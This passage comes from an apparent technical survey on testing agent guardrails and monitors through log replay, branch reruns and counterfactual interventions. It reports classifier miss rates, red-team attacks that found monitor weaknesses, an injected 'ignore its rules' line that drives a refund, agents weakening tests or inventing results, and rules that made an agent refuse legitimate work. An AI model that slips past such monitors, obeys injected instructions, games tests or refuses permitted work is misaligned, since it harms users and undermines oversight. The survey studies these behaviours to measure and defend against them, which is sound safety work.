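| Invented attempts to send data outside the company | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage would cut wrongful blocks from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 harmless calls. But the complete system lets through roughly 9 of the 52 real dangerous actions, instead of 3 or 4.

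The miss rate on real dangerous actions is imprecise, since 9 misses in 52 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set can't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage, so that stage's miss rate may be higher on new actions. Anthropic doesn't explain in the post how it established that the blocked calls among the 10,000 ordinary ones were harmless.

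Anthropic found that when the classifier missed a dangerous action, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, if a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier might treat that as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. To replay this guardrail, a team would need the users' messages as well as the recorded commands.

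The company also used its test sets to compare classifier designs. The classifier did worse on the real dangerous actions when it could read the agent's messages and the tool results. When it could read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

A miss rate from one set of actions may not hold for another. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code live on 128 tasks with deliberately ambiguous limits, such as cancelling one user's old jobs when other users had jobs with similar names. Auto mode let through about four in five of the unsafe actions, partly because the agent often edited files inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. A team that replays only the actions its classifier saw would miss these edits. Ji and colleagues attribute the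 gap between their result and Anthropic's to the different tasks.

#### Adding dangerous actions to the test

Real logs contain many harmless actions and few dangerous ones, so companies add synthetic cases. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the recorded requests that users had approved. That figure measures agreement with the users, including any who approved something carelessly. OpenAI's traffic contained too few dangerous actions to measure safety, so the researchers used synthetic ones. The reviewer correctly refused 90.3% of the synthetic cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions.

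A guardrail's developers may also tune it to the invented cases. Anthropic's August 2026 post describes a test that guards against this. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding runs and showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic changed its classifier, and Apollo tried the new version on another set of attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this isn't an estimate for real traffic, because the attacks were designed to find the classifier's weaknesses.

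### Running part of the agent live

To prevent late refunds like the one in the example, the team might add a check inside the refund tool that blocks refunds for orders delivered more than 30 days ago. Testing that check requires running the tool's new code, so the team uses cut-point replay.

Chronicle, a system by Chawla and Koul, can run a changed guardrail or tool on recorded actions. Developers mark boundaries in the program with one line of code each. Whenever the program reaches one, Chronicle saves the input, the output and details such as the model version. It numbers repeated calls to the same boundary, so the first two calls to the model become agent[1] and agent[2]. For a replay, the developer lists the calls to run live, and every other marked call returns its saved output.

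In the refund run, everything up to the model's $240 request would come from the log. The new refund tool would receive that request with the clock set to the recorded date, and the test would pass if the tool refused the payment.

#### The call-count check

Chronicle returns a boundary's first saved output for the first call, its second for the second call, and so on. If the new code calls the boundary more or fewer times than the old code did, the replay stops with an error.

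Suppose the new refund tool looks up the delivery date itself. The program now looks up the order twice, but the log contains only one lookup, so the replay stops even though the new check may be correct. The team can run the second lookup live against a test copy of the order system or record a new run.

The check doesn't detect when calls happen in a different sequence. For example, if an agent's software fetches the customer's order automatically, an edit could accidentally move that lookup to after the model's decision about the refund. Each call would still happen the recorded number of times, so the replay would continue, and the model's saved decision would hide the mistake. Chawla and Koul note that checking the sequence of the saved calls would add little overhead, but the version they tested doesn't do it. The check also misses any call that the developers forgot to mark, and that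 call runs live.

Counting calls also can't show whether a saved reply still fits the situation. If the new tool refuses the refund, for example, the recorded note to the customer may no longer fit. Some other tools compare the contents of calls. Shadow finds a recorded tool result by the tool's name and arguments, so a request for a different amount wouldn't match the old result. Reenact reports any change in what the agent sends to the model, field by field.

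### Turning an incident into a regression test

A regression test fails if a previously fixed fault comes back. To make one with Chronicle, a team saves the recorded run alongside the agent's code and writes an assertion, a condition that the replay must meet. For the refund run, the assertion would be that the tool refuses the $240 payment. The team's software can then run the test automatically after every code change.

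Chawla and Koul built six incidents to test this. In each one, a model requests an action, a tool carries it out, and the model responds to the result. The original tool does something unsafe, and a corrected version has a check to prevent it.

| Incident | What the original tool does | Check in the corrected tool |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | Uses the order number as the amount | Maximum refund |
| Invoice | Sends the wrong currency | Currency check |
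| Trade | Treats a dollar amount as a number of shares | Maximum trade value |
| Email | Writes to too many people | List of permitted recipients |
| Payout | Pays a substituted account | Account check |
| Deletion | Deletes a production file | Block on deletion |

In the trading incident, a request for about $1,000 of stock leads the original tool to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000.

The test replays the first model call from the log, then runs the tool and the second model call live. For all six incidents, it failed with the original tool and passed with the corrected one. It also passed after a harmless edit to the corrected code.

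Chawla and Koul compared this with full stubbing, which uses full replay as a test. Full stubbing always returned the recorded unsafe result, so the test failed even with the corrected tool.

#### Breaking the corrected tools on purpose

Chawla and Koul used mutation testing to find out whether the tests would catch other faults. They made 192 mutants, which are copies of the corrected tools that each have one small change to the code, such as a different number or comparison. A test "kills" a mutant if it gives a different result for the mutant than for the correct code.

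| Result of the cut-point test | Mutants |
|---|---|
| Killed | 51 |
| Survived because the change made no difference on the recorded input | 110 |
| Survived because the change affected only output that the assertion ignores | 31 |

Full stubbing killed none of the 192, because it never ran the altered code.

No test built from these recordings could have detected the 110 mutants. Some changed code that never ran on the recorded input. Others changed the check without changing its decision on that input. For example, if a tool has a $500 limit and the recorded request is for $7,315, changing "more than $500" to "$500 or more" doesn't affect the decision. Only a recorded request for exactly $500 would reveal that change.

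That leaves 82 mutants whose behaviour changed on the recorded input. Of these, 51 (62%) failed their tests, including every mutant that allowed the recorded unsafe action. The other 31 still blocked the action but changed something else, such as a status label.

This result covers only the recorded action. If someone raised the $500 limit to $5,000, the tool would still block the $7,315 refund and pass the test, but it would allow a mistaken refund of $4,000. A tool that refused every refund would also pass, because the test checks only that the tool blocks the unsafe one. The team can catch both problems by adding recorded requests, including refunds that the tool should pay and amounts just above and below the limit.

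#### How far the evidence goes

Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, corrections and assertions together, and they present the six successes as evidence that the mechanism works, not as a general detection rate. None of the incidents contains a loop or a retry, so they don't test the call-count check where it would matter most.

The comparison with full stubbing also favors Chronicle from the start, because a test that never runs the tool can't detect a change in the tool's code. The paper doesn't compare Chronicle with an ordinary test that passes the recorded arguments straight to the tool, though such a test would run the same check. Cut-point replay is more useful when a fault depends on the code around the tool, for example if that code ignores a refusal and reports the payment as complete.

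The incidents use simulated models that always give the same reply. Full replay produced identical results in 20 repetitions, but little could vary because the outputs were saved and the models were simulated. The timing also depends on the simulation. The six cut-point tests took 3.6 milliseconds in total, with the second model call in each running live on a simulated model. With a real model, that call would take longer, could cost money and might give a different reply each time. A team can avoid the call by ending the test as soon as the tool has refused the payment.

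Chawla and Koul did use a real model to measure how much recording slows down calls. They made 50 calls to a small Qwen model on a laptop with recording on and 50 with it off, and found no detectable difference in speed.

Chronicle also can't yet reproduce some failures. If a payment system reported an error by raising an exception, a replay that takes that call from the log doesn't raise the exception again, so a team couldn't use the recorded error to test whether new code handles a failed payment correctly. Chronicle also doesn't capture tool calls that run at the same time.

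#### Tools that change things

Any tool that runs live during a replay can have real effects, so Chawla and Koul advise running destructive tools in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. For example, a corrected refund tool should refuse the recorded payment, but the team is still testing whether the correction works. If it doesn't, running the tool outside a sandbox could issue a real refund.

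Replaying a tool call can repeat a real action, such as a payment, and replay products handle this risk differently. In the current version of Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric, a tool that changes data and has no recorded result runs only if the operator has explicitly permitted that type of change. According to ZenML's documentation, tool calls during a replay go to the live tools unless the user chooses another setting. Reenact never reruns a data-changing tool during a replay, which prevents a second payment but also prevents a team from using the replay to test a rewritten refund tool.

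## When a log settles what a changed guardrail would do

Verdict replay can count the refunds that a new rule would block. The shop also needs to know how much harm the agent would do under that rule, which depends on what happens after each block. Zhao and colleagues work out how much of the answer is already in a log. Their method replays each recorded run under the new rule up to the first deviation, then sorts the run by what the new rule does at that point.

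### Sorting runs by their first deviation

The paper explains the method with an invented run of four tool calls. Before each call, a second model, the monitor, scores how risky the call looks. The scores are 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The old guardrail allowed every call, and the new one acts on any score above 0.94. Both guardrails allow the first two calls, but the new one acts on the third, so the third call is the first deviation.

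At the third call, a stopping guardrail would end the run, while a retry guardrail would block the call and let the agent try something else. With a threshold of 0.98, neither would have acted, so the recorded outcome would still hold.

| Case | What the new rule does | Where the outcome comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Gives the old verdict on every call | The log |
| Stop | Ends the run at the first deviation | The log up to the stop, plus a value that the company assigns to a stopped run |
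| Continue | Changes a verdict and lets the agent carry on | Similar recorded cases, new runs, or upper and lower limits |

The harm rate under the new rule is the sum of the three cases:

P_new(harm) = P_old(harm and agree) + E_old[b(h) × stop] + P_new(harm and continue)

P_old is a probability under the old rule, which the team can estimate from the log, and P_new is a probability under the new rule. In the middle term, h is the run's history up to the stop, and b(h) is the probability of harm that the company assigns to a run stopped after that history. "Stop" equals 1 for a stopped run and 0 otherwise, and E_old averages over the logged runs. The formula also works for other losses, such as cost or failed tasks.

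The log lacks the behavior needed to judge a new guardrail only when a run would continue after the new guardrail's decision differs from the old one's, and a stopping guardrail ends the run at that point. Suppose the refund team replays 1,000 runs under a new stopping guardrail. In 940 runs, the old and new guardrails make the same decisions, and 4 of those runs were harmful. The new guardrail would stop the other 60 before any harm. If the company treats a stopped run as harmless from then on, the harm rate is 4 in 1,000, or 0.4%, and the team doesn't have to run the agent again.

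Zhao and colleagues compared predictions of this kind with live runs. Their main test environment is a sandbox where an agent does coding tasks by typing shell commands. They count a run as harmful if the agent breaks one of four rules, such as using the network or changing files outside its permitted folders. From a log of 1,000 runs, they predicted a harm rate of 3.9% under a stopping guardrail, and 1,000 live runs gave 3.0%. The difference was within the 3-percentage-point margin they had set in advance. In a simulation of airline customer service, they predicted 555 harmful runs in 1,200 and observed 554. The margin was again 3 points, which is wide for a guardrail that lowered the harm rate by only about 5 points.

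### Why the log must record when harm occurred

Some logs record only whether a run caused harm, not which call caused it. With such a log, we can't tell whether even a guardrail that stops the run would have prevented harm in the four-call run. It would have prevented harm caused by the fourth call, but not by the second, which came before the stop. The record is the same in both cases, so collecting more records of this kind wouldn't help.

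Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this. A log is sufficient for the agree and stop terms, regardless of how the old system behaved, only if any two runs with identical records contribute the same amount to those terms. The log must therefore record anything that would change a run's contribution, though it doesn't have to record everything.

The timing of harm within a run affects the harm ceiling, which is the highest harm rate that the data can't rule out at 95% confidence. In a log of 300 runs that recorded harm at each step, 12 runs counted as harmful under the stopping guardrail, and the ceiling was 6.4%. Without the timing, any harm in a stopped run must be assumed to have come before the stop, which raised the count to 37 and the ceiling to 15.9%, about 2.5 times as high. In a second log of 1,000 runs, the ceiling rose from 5.1% to 11.1%.

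A team that forgot to record the timing can sometimes recover it. In the airline environment, the state of the booking database depends only on the agent's tool calls, so Zhao and colleagues ran an automatic checker on the recorded calls and recovered the timing in all 1,200 runs. The refund team could do the same with payments, but not with a harm that someone has to judge from a later complaint.

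### What the argument assumes

Replay requires each rule to give the same verdict every time it receives the same recorded input. A dollar threshold does, but a classifier may not, for the same reasons that a language model's answers vary. The argument also rests on three assumptions that no log can confirm.

A log can settle what a changed guardrail would do only if nothing else changes. The model, tools, users and sources of randomness must all behave as they did when the company recorded the log. But outside providers update models and tools without asking, and the guardrail itself can change how people behave. If a new rule sends staff 40 approval requests an hour instead of 5, they may read each one less carefully, as the testers in Anthropic's study seem to have done. The company then has to estimate that effect separately, because its log comes from a time when staff had fewer requests.

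The agent must also not anticipate the change, so nothing it reads before the first deviation may reveal the new rule. Yet companies often have a good reason to tell an agent about its guardrail. For example, an agent that knows about the $100 threshold can warn a customer that a refund will take a day. Zhao and colleagues ran the same 400 tasks with a stopping guardrail twice, once with a prompt that didn't mention it and once with a prompt that did. The guardrail ended 153 runs without the announcement and 181 with it, an increase of 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 12). Replay from a log without the announcement had predicted roughly the lower count. The harm rate was 10 runs in 400 in both cases.

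The paper doesn't establish that the agent was reacting to the guardrail itself, since almost any edit to a prompt can change behavior. But the prediction fails either way, so a team that plans to announce a rule should test the announcement as a prompt change.

Telling an agent the rules can have a much larger effect. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2027) tested a guardrail made only of instructions, which never intercepts an action. They derived 15 rules from records of 461 failures by coding agents, then ran Claude Code on 100 other tasks, three times with the rules and three times without. Each task included a step designed to provoke bad behavior. The share of runs with an abnormal action, such as weakening a test or inventing a result, fell from 69.0% to 26.7%. But the agent also refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of runs with the rules, which it never did without them. The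 reviewers could tell which runs used the rules, and that may have influenced their judgments. Still, a log from the agent without the rules contains none of this over-refusal, so replaying it would not reveal the problem.

The remaining assumption concerns the value of a stop. Zhao and colleagues count a stopped run as a failed task, keep any harm and cost from before the stop, and assume that no harm follows. However, stopping an agent can itself do harm. If the refund agent has cancelled an order but not yet returned the money, a stop leaves the customer with neither. In their log of 1,000 runs, the guardrail would have stopped 372 before any harm. If each of those runs later led to harm with probability p, the total harm rate would be

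0.039 + 0.372p

which passes 10% once p exceeds about 16%. The old guardrail never stopped a run, so the log contains no evidence about p. A company could also choose a value that favors the change it wants, which is a good reason to fix the value before anyone sees the results.

### Why tightening is easier to assess than loosening

Bank and court records have a similar gap. A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it made the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge released them. An analyst can estimate how a stricter bank would have done by removing some of the loans and recalculating the losses. The same records can't show how a more lenient bank would have done, because the rejected applicants had no loan to repay. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. Assuming that rejected applicants resemble accepted ones is risky,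 because the bank rejected them for reasons that its records may not fully capture.

If the old guardrail blocked a refund, the log records the request but not what would have happened had the refund gone through. Zhao and colleagues construct a simple case in which the old guardrail blocks every action and the new one allows every action. An action does damage only if some piece of the system's state is out of date, and the log doesn't record that state. The damage rate under the new guardrail would equal the share of runs in which the state is out of date, but the log looks the same whether that share is 10% or 90%. Recording the state would show what the damage rate would be.

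They therefore advise companies to log the agent's decisions under the most permissive safe guardrail, then replay stricter guardrails against that log. This is easy in a sandbox, but in a live shop the company has to tolerate the permissive guardrail while the log builds up, perhaps before it knows whether that guardrail is safe.

A stricter guardrail is easy to assess from a log only if it ends the run. If it refuses an action and lets the agent try again, the log doesn't show how the agent would respond. If it requires a person to approve an action, such as a refund, the rest of the log may still apply when the person approves and the agent notices nothing unusual. If the person refuses, the agent continues from a point that the log doesn't cover.

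Some guardrails act even earlier. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeMCP* that existing guardrails tend to end an agent's work instead of steering it towards a safe way of finishing. Their system removes risky tools from the agent's list, and if the agent still makes a call that looks unsafe, it blocks the call and returns an error. When a tool is removed, the new run first differs from the logged one when the agent reads the shorter list. The log can't settle what happens after that, even if the agent never used the missing tool in the original run, because the model now has a different input.

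### Support, and why agent logs usually lack it

A log can settle what would happen in a run that continues if the log already contains enough examples of the situations and actions that the change would produce. This condition is called support, and the Yahoo study by Li and colleagues relied on it. In a simplified version of their method, a website picks one of four news stories at random for each visit. A new way of choosing stories will agree with the random pick on about a quarter of the visits. Because chance alone decided which visits those were, their click rate is a fair estimate of what the new way would have achieved on all visits.

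The random picks are essential because if the site had always shown sports stories to younger readers, its records would not show how those readers respond to politics. Most guardrails follow a fixed rule like that one. The refund agent's guardrail allowed every refund of $500 or less, so the log contains no refused refund of $240. Importance weighting, which gives some recorded choices more weight than others, can't help when the choice never occurred.

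Agents also make many decisions in a row, while the news estimate concerns one choice per visit, so Zhao and colleagues set stricter conditions. Every input the change would give to an unchanged part of the system must have had some chance of occurring at the same point under the old rule. The log must record those inputs, everything the new rule reads, and everything needed to measure the outcome. If the old guardrail never refused anything, a retry guardrail fails these conditions as soon as the model reads a refusal message. The paper proves that a log meeting the conditions is enough, but its experiments don't test such a log.

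A company could create support by refusing a small random share of refunds and recording how the agent responds, though some customers would be refused for no good reason. Without randomization, a team might compare runs that met a refusal with runs that didn't and credit the whole difference to the guardrail. But refusals probably occur more often in difficult or suspicious cases, so the two groups would have differed anyway. Zhang (2026) makes this point in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* about agents that decide for themselves when to look up a stored skill. The agent chooses which runs include a lookup, so the difference between runs with and without one is not the effect of the lookup.

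### Bounds, and reruns that narrow them

When a log lacks support, the team can still calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose the new guardrail in the earlier example is a retry guardrail. As before, 940 of the 1,000 runs agree with the log, and 4 of those were harmful. In the other 60, the new guardrail would refuse an action before any harm occurred. The overall harm rate would be 0.4% (4 in 1,000) if the agent never does harm after a refusal, and 6.4% (64 in 1,000) if it always does. The log can't narrow this range, because both kinds of agent would have produced the same records under the old rule.

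The team can narrow the estimate by starting a branch run from the refusal in each of the 60 open runs. The other 940 don't need rerunning. If 3 of the branch runs are harmful, the estimate is 7 in 1,000, or 0.7%. If there are too many open runs to rerun, the team can rerun a random sample.

The bounds get wider as runs get longer, because each extra step brings another chance of a refusal. Zhao and colleagues measured this on 600 runs of up to 40 steps. When they cut every run off after its first step, 77% of runs agreed with a retry guardrail, and the bounds on harm were 1.8% and 3.0%. Over the full 40 steps, 57% agreed and the bounds were 4.3% and 47.3%. For a stopping guardrail, the estimate stayed at 4.3% from the fifteenth step onward, or 6.7% counting every run with an unknown outcome as harmful.

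#### How many reruns a decision needs

The 0.7% estimate is also uncertain because it rests on only seven harmful runs. Its 95% confidence interval is about 0.3% to 1.4%. If the shop accepts the new guardrail only when the harm rate is below 1%, the 60 reruns are not enough to decide whether to accept it.

Zhao and colleagues derive a minimum for the average number of reruns that a reliable decision needs:

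N ≥ kl(1 − β, α) / kl(p, p̄), where p̄ = p + ζ/m − γ

Here α is the highest acceptable chance of approving a change that misses the target, and β is the chance of failing to approve one that meets it. The harm rate among the open runs is p, the share of runs left open is m, and ζ is the gap between the true overall harm rate and the target. The last term, γ, is the most by which a restored run's chance of harm may differ from a live run's. The function kl measures how hard it is to tell two probabilities apart:

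kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Suppose the refund team's estimates match the true rates. Then p is 0.05, m is 0.06, and ζ is 0.003, the difference between 0.7% and 1%. With perfect restoration, p̄ is 0.10, so the team has to distinguish a 5% harm rate among the open runs from a 10% rate. If α and β are both 5%, this requires at least 159 reruns. At 60 open runs per 1,000, the team needs a log of about 2,650 runs. A live test would need at least 5,200 runs, because it would have to distinguish 0.7% from 1% across all runs.

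The comparison makes the reruns look somewhat better than they are, because it treats the log's own figures as exact and assumes that the runs are independent and that every open run is equally likely to turn harmful. Restoration errors also quickly raise the number of reruns needed. If γ is 2 percentage points, the team needs about 380. At 5 points, the possible error is as large as the gap between 5% and 10%, so no number of reruns can settle the decision.

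### Two retry guardrails and one log

In their largest experiment, Zhao and colleagues used a log of 7,200 runs from the coding sandbox, made with a guardrail that allowed everything. They wanted to use this log to assess two retry guardrails, each allowing the agent two retries. The looser guardrail would have refused something in 14% of runs and the stricter one in 41%.

The researchers had decided in advance to approve a guardrail only if the data showed, at 95% confidence, that the harm rate was at most 25% and that the agent completed at least 37% of its tasks. They then started a branch run from a snapshot at each of the 3,961 first refusals. They fixed their predictions before looking at the live results.

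| Harm rate | Looser guardrail | Stricter guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Log plus branch runs | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision, from branch runs and from live runs | Decline | Approve |

The log alone was not enough to decide either case, because the 25% limit falls inside both sets of bounds. With the branch runs added, the estimates came within 1.5 percentage points of the live results, the margin the researchers had set, and led to the same decisions as those results.

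The stricter guardrail's decisions matched the log in 4,271 runs, 387 of which were harmful. In another 92 runs, its first refusal came at the last possible step, so the agent had no chance to respond, and 23 of these runs were already harmful. The other 2,837 runs continued, and 730 of them ended with recorded harm. In total, 1,140 of the 7,200 runs, or 15.8%, were harmful.

Simpler ways of reading the same log gave less accurate results. Counting every refusal as the end of the run put harm at 24.5% for the looser guardrail and 10.0% for the stricter one. This method would have wrongly passed the looser guardrail and wrongly failed the stricter one, because it counted so few of the stricter one's runs as completing their tasks. Deleting the blocked calls and keeping the rest of each record led to the right decisions but overstated live harm by more than 2 percentage points for both guardrails.

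The branch runs weren't perfect either. Zhao and colleagues made four comparisons of this kind, including one with a smaller agent and one in the airline environment, and live harm was 0.1 to 0.8 points higher than predicted in all four. The differences are small, but their consistent direction suggests that the restored runs may have differed from live ones in some way. The restoration checks compared only the files, so they could have missed a difference like the one in Liu and Lu's login tokens.

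#### What the reruns cost

The branch runs took 31,706 calls to the agent's model. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a live test would have needed about twice as many to reach both decisions 90% of the time. They worked out the size of that test afterwards from live results that a real team wouldn't have.

The saving also depends on already having the log. Creating the log took another 102,779 calls. Counting those, the live test would have needed less than half as many calls as the log and the branch runs together. Replay therefore saves calls for a company whose agent has already done the work for its customers, but not for one that would have to create a log just for the test.

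The method needs snapshots saved during the original runs, which an ordinary log doesn't include. The researchers saved one before every step with a monitor score above a low threshold, for a total of 16,456 snapshots and 441 GB. Each took about three seconds to save. A team can save fewer, because a guardrail with a fixed threshold always blocks first at a step whose score is higher than every earlier score. In the four-call run, that could be the first, second or third call, depending on the threshold. It could never be the fourth, which scored 0.30, because any threshold that catches 0.30 also catches the earlier call that scored 0.97. Saving snapshots only before steps that set a new high would have cut the total to 6,332 snapshots and 173 GB.

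#### Starting from the right state

Another of the paper's experiments shows that a test can misestimate how often an agent breaks rules if it starts from the wrong state. One agent works on a task for up to seven steps, then a second agent takes over in the same workspace for up to eight. The second agent sees the files but not the first agent's conversation. It broke a rule in 11.5% of 1,600 live relays. The rate was 17.8% when the researchers tested it alone on the same tasks in a clean workspace, and about 11.8% when they started it from a snapshot of the workspace the first agent had left.

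Here the clean start made the agent look more dangerous than it was in the relay. In another system, a clean start could hide a danger, for example if the first agent tends to leave passwords in a file.

Testing the agents separately also gave a poor estimate of how often both would fail. Both broke a rule in 8.5% of relays, about four times the product of their individual rates, probably because some tasks make both agents more likely to break a rule. Separate logs for the two agents, without their shared state, are consistent with any joint rate from 0% to 11.5%. Recording each task's risk class raises the lower limit to 3.1%.

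### What agents do after a block

The figures from the 7,200-run log also give an idea of how agents respond to refusals. With no guardrail, 34.5% of runs were harmful. The stricter retry guardrail cut this to 16.5% in live runs, so refusals often prevented harm. But some agents then caused harm another way. The paper's counts imply that in about 2,500 runs, the guardrail refused an action before any harm had occurred and the agent still had steps left. In roughly one in six of those runs, the agent went on to break a rule.

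A refusal can also help an agent finish its task properly. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to detect when a web agent breaks a stated rule, such as a spending limit. They used it to check actions before a simulated web agent carried them out. The share of tasks the agent completed without breaking a rule rose from 10.20% to 16.33%. Ending runs could not have raised that figure except by chance, so the agent must sometimes have found a permitted way to finish. The gain may rest on very few tasks, since 5 and 8 successes out of 49 would give these percentages.

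In *OSGUARD*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) followed individual tasks with and without a retry guardrail. They took ordinary desktop tasks that the agent could already do and added a hazard to each. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the browser holds other history that the agent should leave alone. The guardrail explained each refusal, and the agent could try twice more before the run ended.

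| Outcome, 45 tasks | Without the guardrail | With the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Completed unsafely | 37.8% | 33.3% |
| Ended after repeated refusals | – | 4.4% |

The guardrail changed the result of only three tasks. In one, the agent found a safe way to finish a task it had previously done unsafely. In another, the guardrail ended a run that would have been unsafe. In the third, it ended a run that had succeeded without it. The guardrail changed so few results largely because it was poor at recognizing these hazards. It was right 79.9% of the time on a separate set of single actions, but only about half the time on actions taken from tasks like these. The result is therefore better evidence of missed detections than of how the agent responds to a refusal.

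These studies used different agents, tasks and refusal messages, and the effect of a block ranged from almost none to halving the harm, so the refund team can't use a figure from any of them for the continue term in its calculation. It has to rerun its own agent from the points where the new guardrail would refuse.

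## Changing the context or one decision and running the agent forward

In the refund run, the agent paid out $240 after opening a message whose last line told it to ignore its rules. The log can't show whether that line caused the refund, because the line was there when the agent decided. To find out, the team has to remove the line, start branch runs just after the agent opened the message, and see whether the agent still issues the refund.

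Shah calls a change to one part of a recorded run an intervention. The agent then makes every later decision again. Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, offers five kinds of intervention.

| Intervention | What the team changes | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw a decision | Nothing, but the model chooses again from the same context | The agent reaches step 3 again and may or may not propose the refund |
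| Force an action | The action at one step | At step 3, the agent declines the refund |
| Replace a tool result | What the agent reads after a call | At step 2, the message arrives without its last line |
| Edit the history | Any earlier text in the context | The prompt now says that a customer's message is never an instruction |
| Swap the model | The model, from one step onward | A newer model takes over at step 3 |

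The team runs the agent forward many times and counts how many continuations end badly, which estimates

P(bad | do(change at step k))

The "do" means that the team imposed the change, instead of picking out runs where it happened to occur.

Redrawing the decision with the context unchanged provides the baseline. Suppose the agent issues the refund in 70 of 100 continuations with the message intact and in 12 of 100 without its last line. The line then raises the refund rate by 58 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47 to 69. If the team instead compared the 12% with the logged run, in which the agent issued the refund, it would get 88 points. That overstates the line's effect, because the agent doesn't always issue the refund even when the message is intact.

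### Choosing what to edit

Deleting only the last line of the message, which contains the planted instruction, is a better test than deleting the whole message. Deleting the whole message also removes the complaint about the scratch, so a fall in refunds wouldn't show that the instruction was responsible. The team can also replace that line with a harmless one of similar length, in case the agent is reacting to the shape of the message. To check whether the agent applies the 30-day policy at all, the team can change the delivery date in the order lookup from 52 days ago to 20. If the refund rate stays the same, the agent is probably ignoring the date.

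Editing the context can also create a situation that would never arise. Suppose the agent wrote "the customer wants me to override the policy" before it proposed the refund. If the team removes the line from the message but leaves the agent's comment, the model reads a remark about text that isn't there. If the team changes the price in the lookup to $90 while the order system still holds $240, the payment tool may reject a refund that looks correct to the agent. The team may then learn little about how the agent would handle real customers, so the team should look for every later part of the context that depends on the changed text.

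Prompt edits have a similar problem. If the team adds a sentence to the prompt just before step 3, the agent has already made its two lookups under the old prompt. The test shows only how the new sentence affects the decision at step 3. If the sentence had been there from the start, the agent might have looked up the refund policy first and reached step 3 with a different context.

### Two meanings of "would have"

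"Without that line, the agent would not have issued the refund" could mean that new runs would issue it less often, or that this particular run would not have issued it if all its chance events had stayed the same. The figures of 70% and 12% support only the claim about new runs.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a model that says its favorite color is blue, the color of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and asks the model to finish the reply, it draws new random numbers and may go on to thank the user for asking. If it reuses the original random numbers, it follows the pattern of the first reply and adds that purple is the color of lavender.

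Replay normally answers the question about new runs, because every continuation draws new random numbers. To answer the question about this run, the team has to control how the model picks each token. Chatzi and colleagues use this rule:

next token = the token t with the highest value of log p(t) + u(t)

Here p(t) is the probability that the model gives to token t, and u(t) is a random number drawn separately for each token from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. The rule picks each token with probability exactly p(t). The team reuses the old values of u in the replay, so the edit changes only p.

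Suppose the agent makes the refund decision with a single token, "refund" or "decline", and "refund" had a 60% chance in the original context. The values in the table follow from the rule.

| New runs that would refund after the edit | Runs that refunded before the edit and still would |
|---|---|
| 70% | 100% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 6% | 10% |

A run that ended in a refund must have drawn random numbers that favored one. If the edit makes a refund more likely, replaying the run with the same numbers still produces a refund. If the edit lowers the chance of a refund from 60% to 30%, most runs with new random numbers will decline it, but this run, replayed with its original numbers, still has a 50% chance of ending in a refund.

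Chatzi and colleagues reuse the random numbers by storing the random generator's state at every token, which adds almost no overhead. Restarting from the same seed isn't enough, because the edited text has a different length and the random numbers no longer line up with the same positions. They tested this on two open 8-billion-parameter models. A team that rents a model from a provider usually can't replace the code that picks its tokens.

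If nobody stored the random numbers, a team with access to the model's token scores can partly reconstruct them. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes how to draw from the sets of numbers that could have produced the recorded text. Many sets fit, so the method gives a range of texts the run might have produced with the change. It also depends on an assumption about how the model sampled. Two sampling methods can give each token the same probability and still lead to different texts for this particular run, so if the method is unknown, no number of logs or reruns can determine what the run would have written.

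Reusing random numbers for each token can also mislead when the agent picks from a list. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) describe an agent in a text game that meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In the edited version it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the lion. Keeping the old numbers favors "2" again, so a cautious agent appears to turn reckless. Their method first sorts actions into categories, such as cautious and courageous, and carries over the category instead of the token. It needs only samples from the model, so it also works with rented models, but the answer depends on the choice of categories. They prove that averaging these single-run answers over all possible chance events gives the same distribution as new runs.

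A team deciding whether to release a new prompt needs to know how the agent would behave in new runs, since future customers' runs will use new random numbers. What would have happened in one particular past run matters more in a dispute over a single payment. To answer that question, the team must also keep the environment's chance events fixed by restoring its random generator to the right position, as in Liu and Lu's test with the reset codes.

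### Finding the decision that settled the outcome

When a long run fails, the team may not know which step to suspect. Shah's tool resamples each step in turn, keeping the earlier steps as recorded, and measures how far the share of bad outcomes falls from the logged run's 100%.

But resampling a step also resamples every step after it. Suppose the refund agent always makes the same two lookups and then issues the refund 70% of the time.

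| Step redrawn | Continuations with a bad refund | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 70% | 30 points |
| 2. Read the message | 70% | 30 points |
| 3. Issue the refund | 70% | 30 points |
| 4. Write to the customer | 100% | None |

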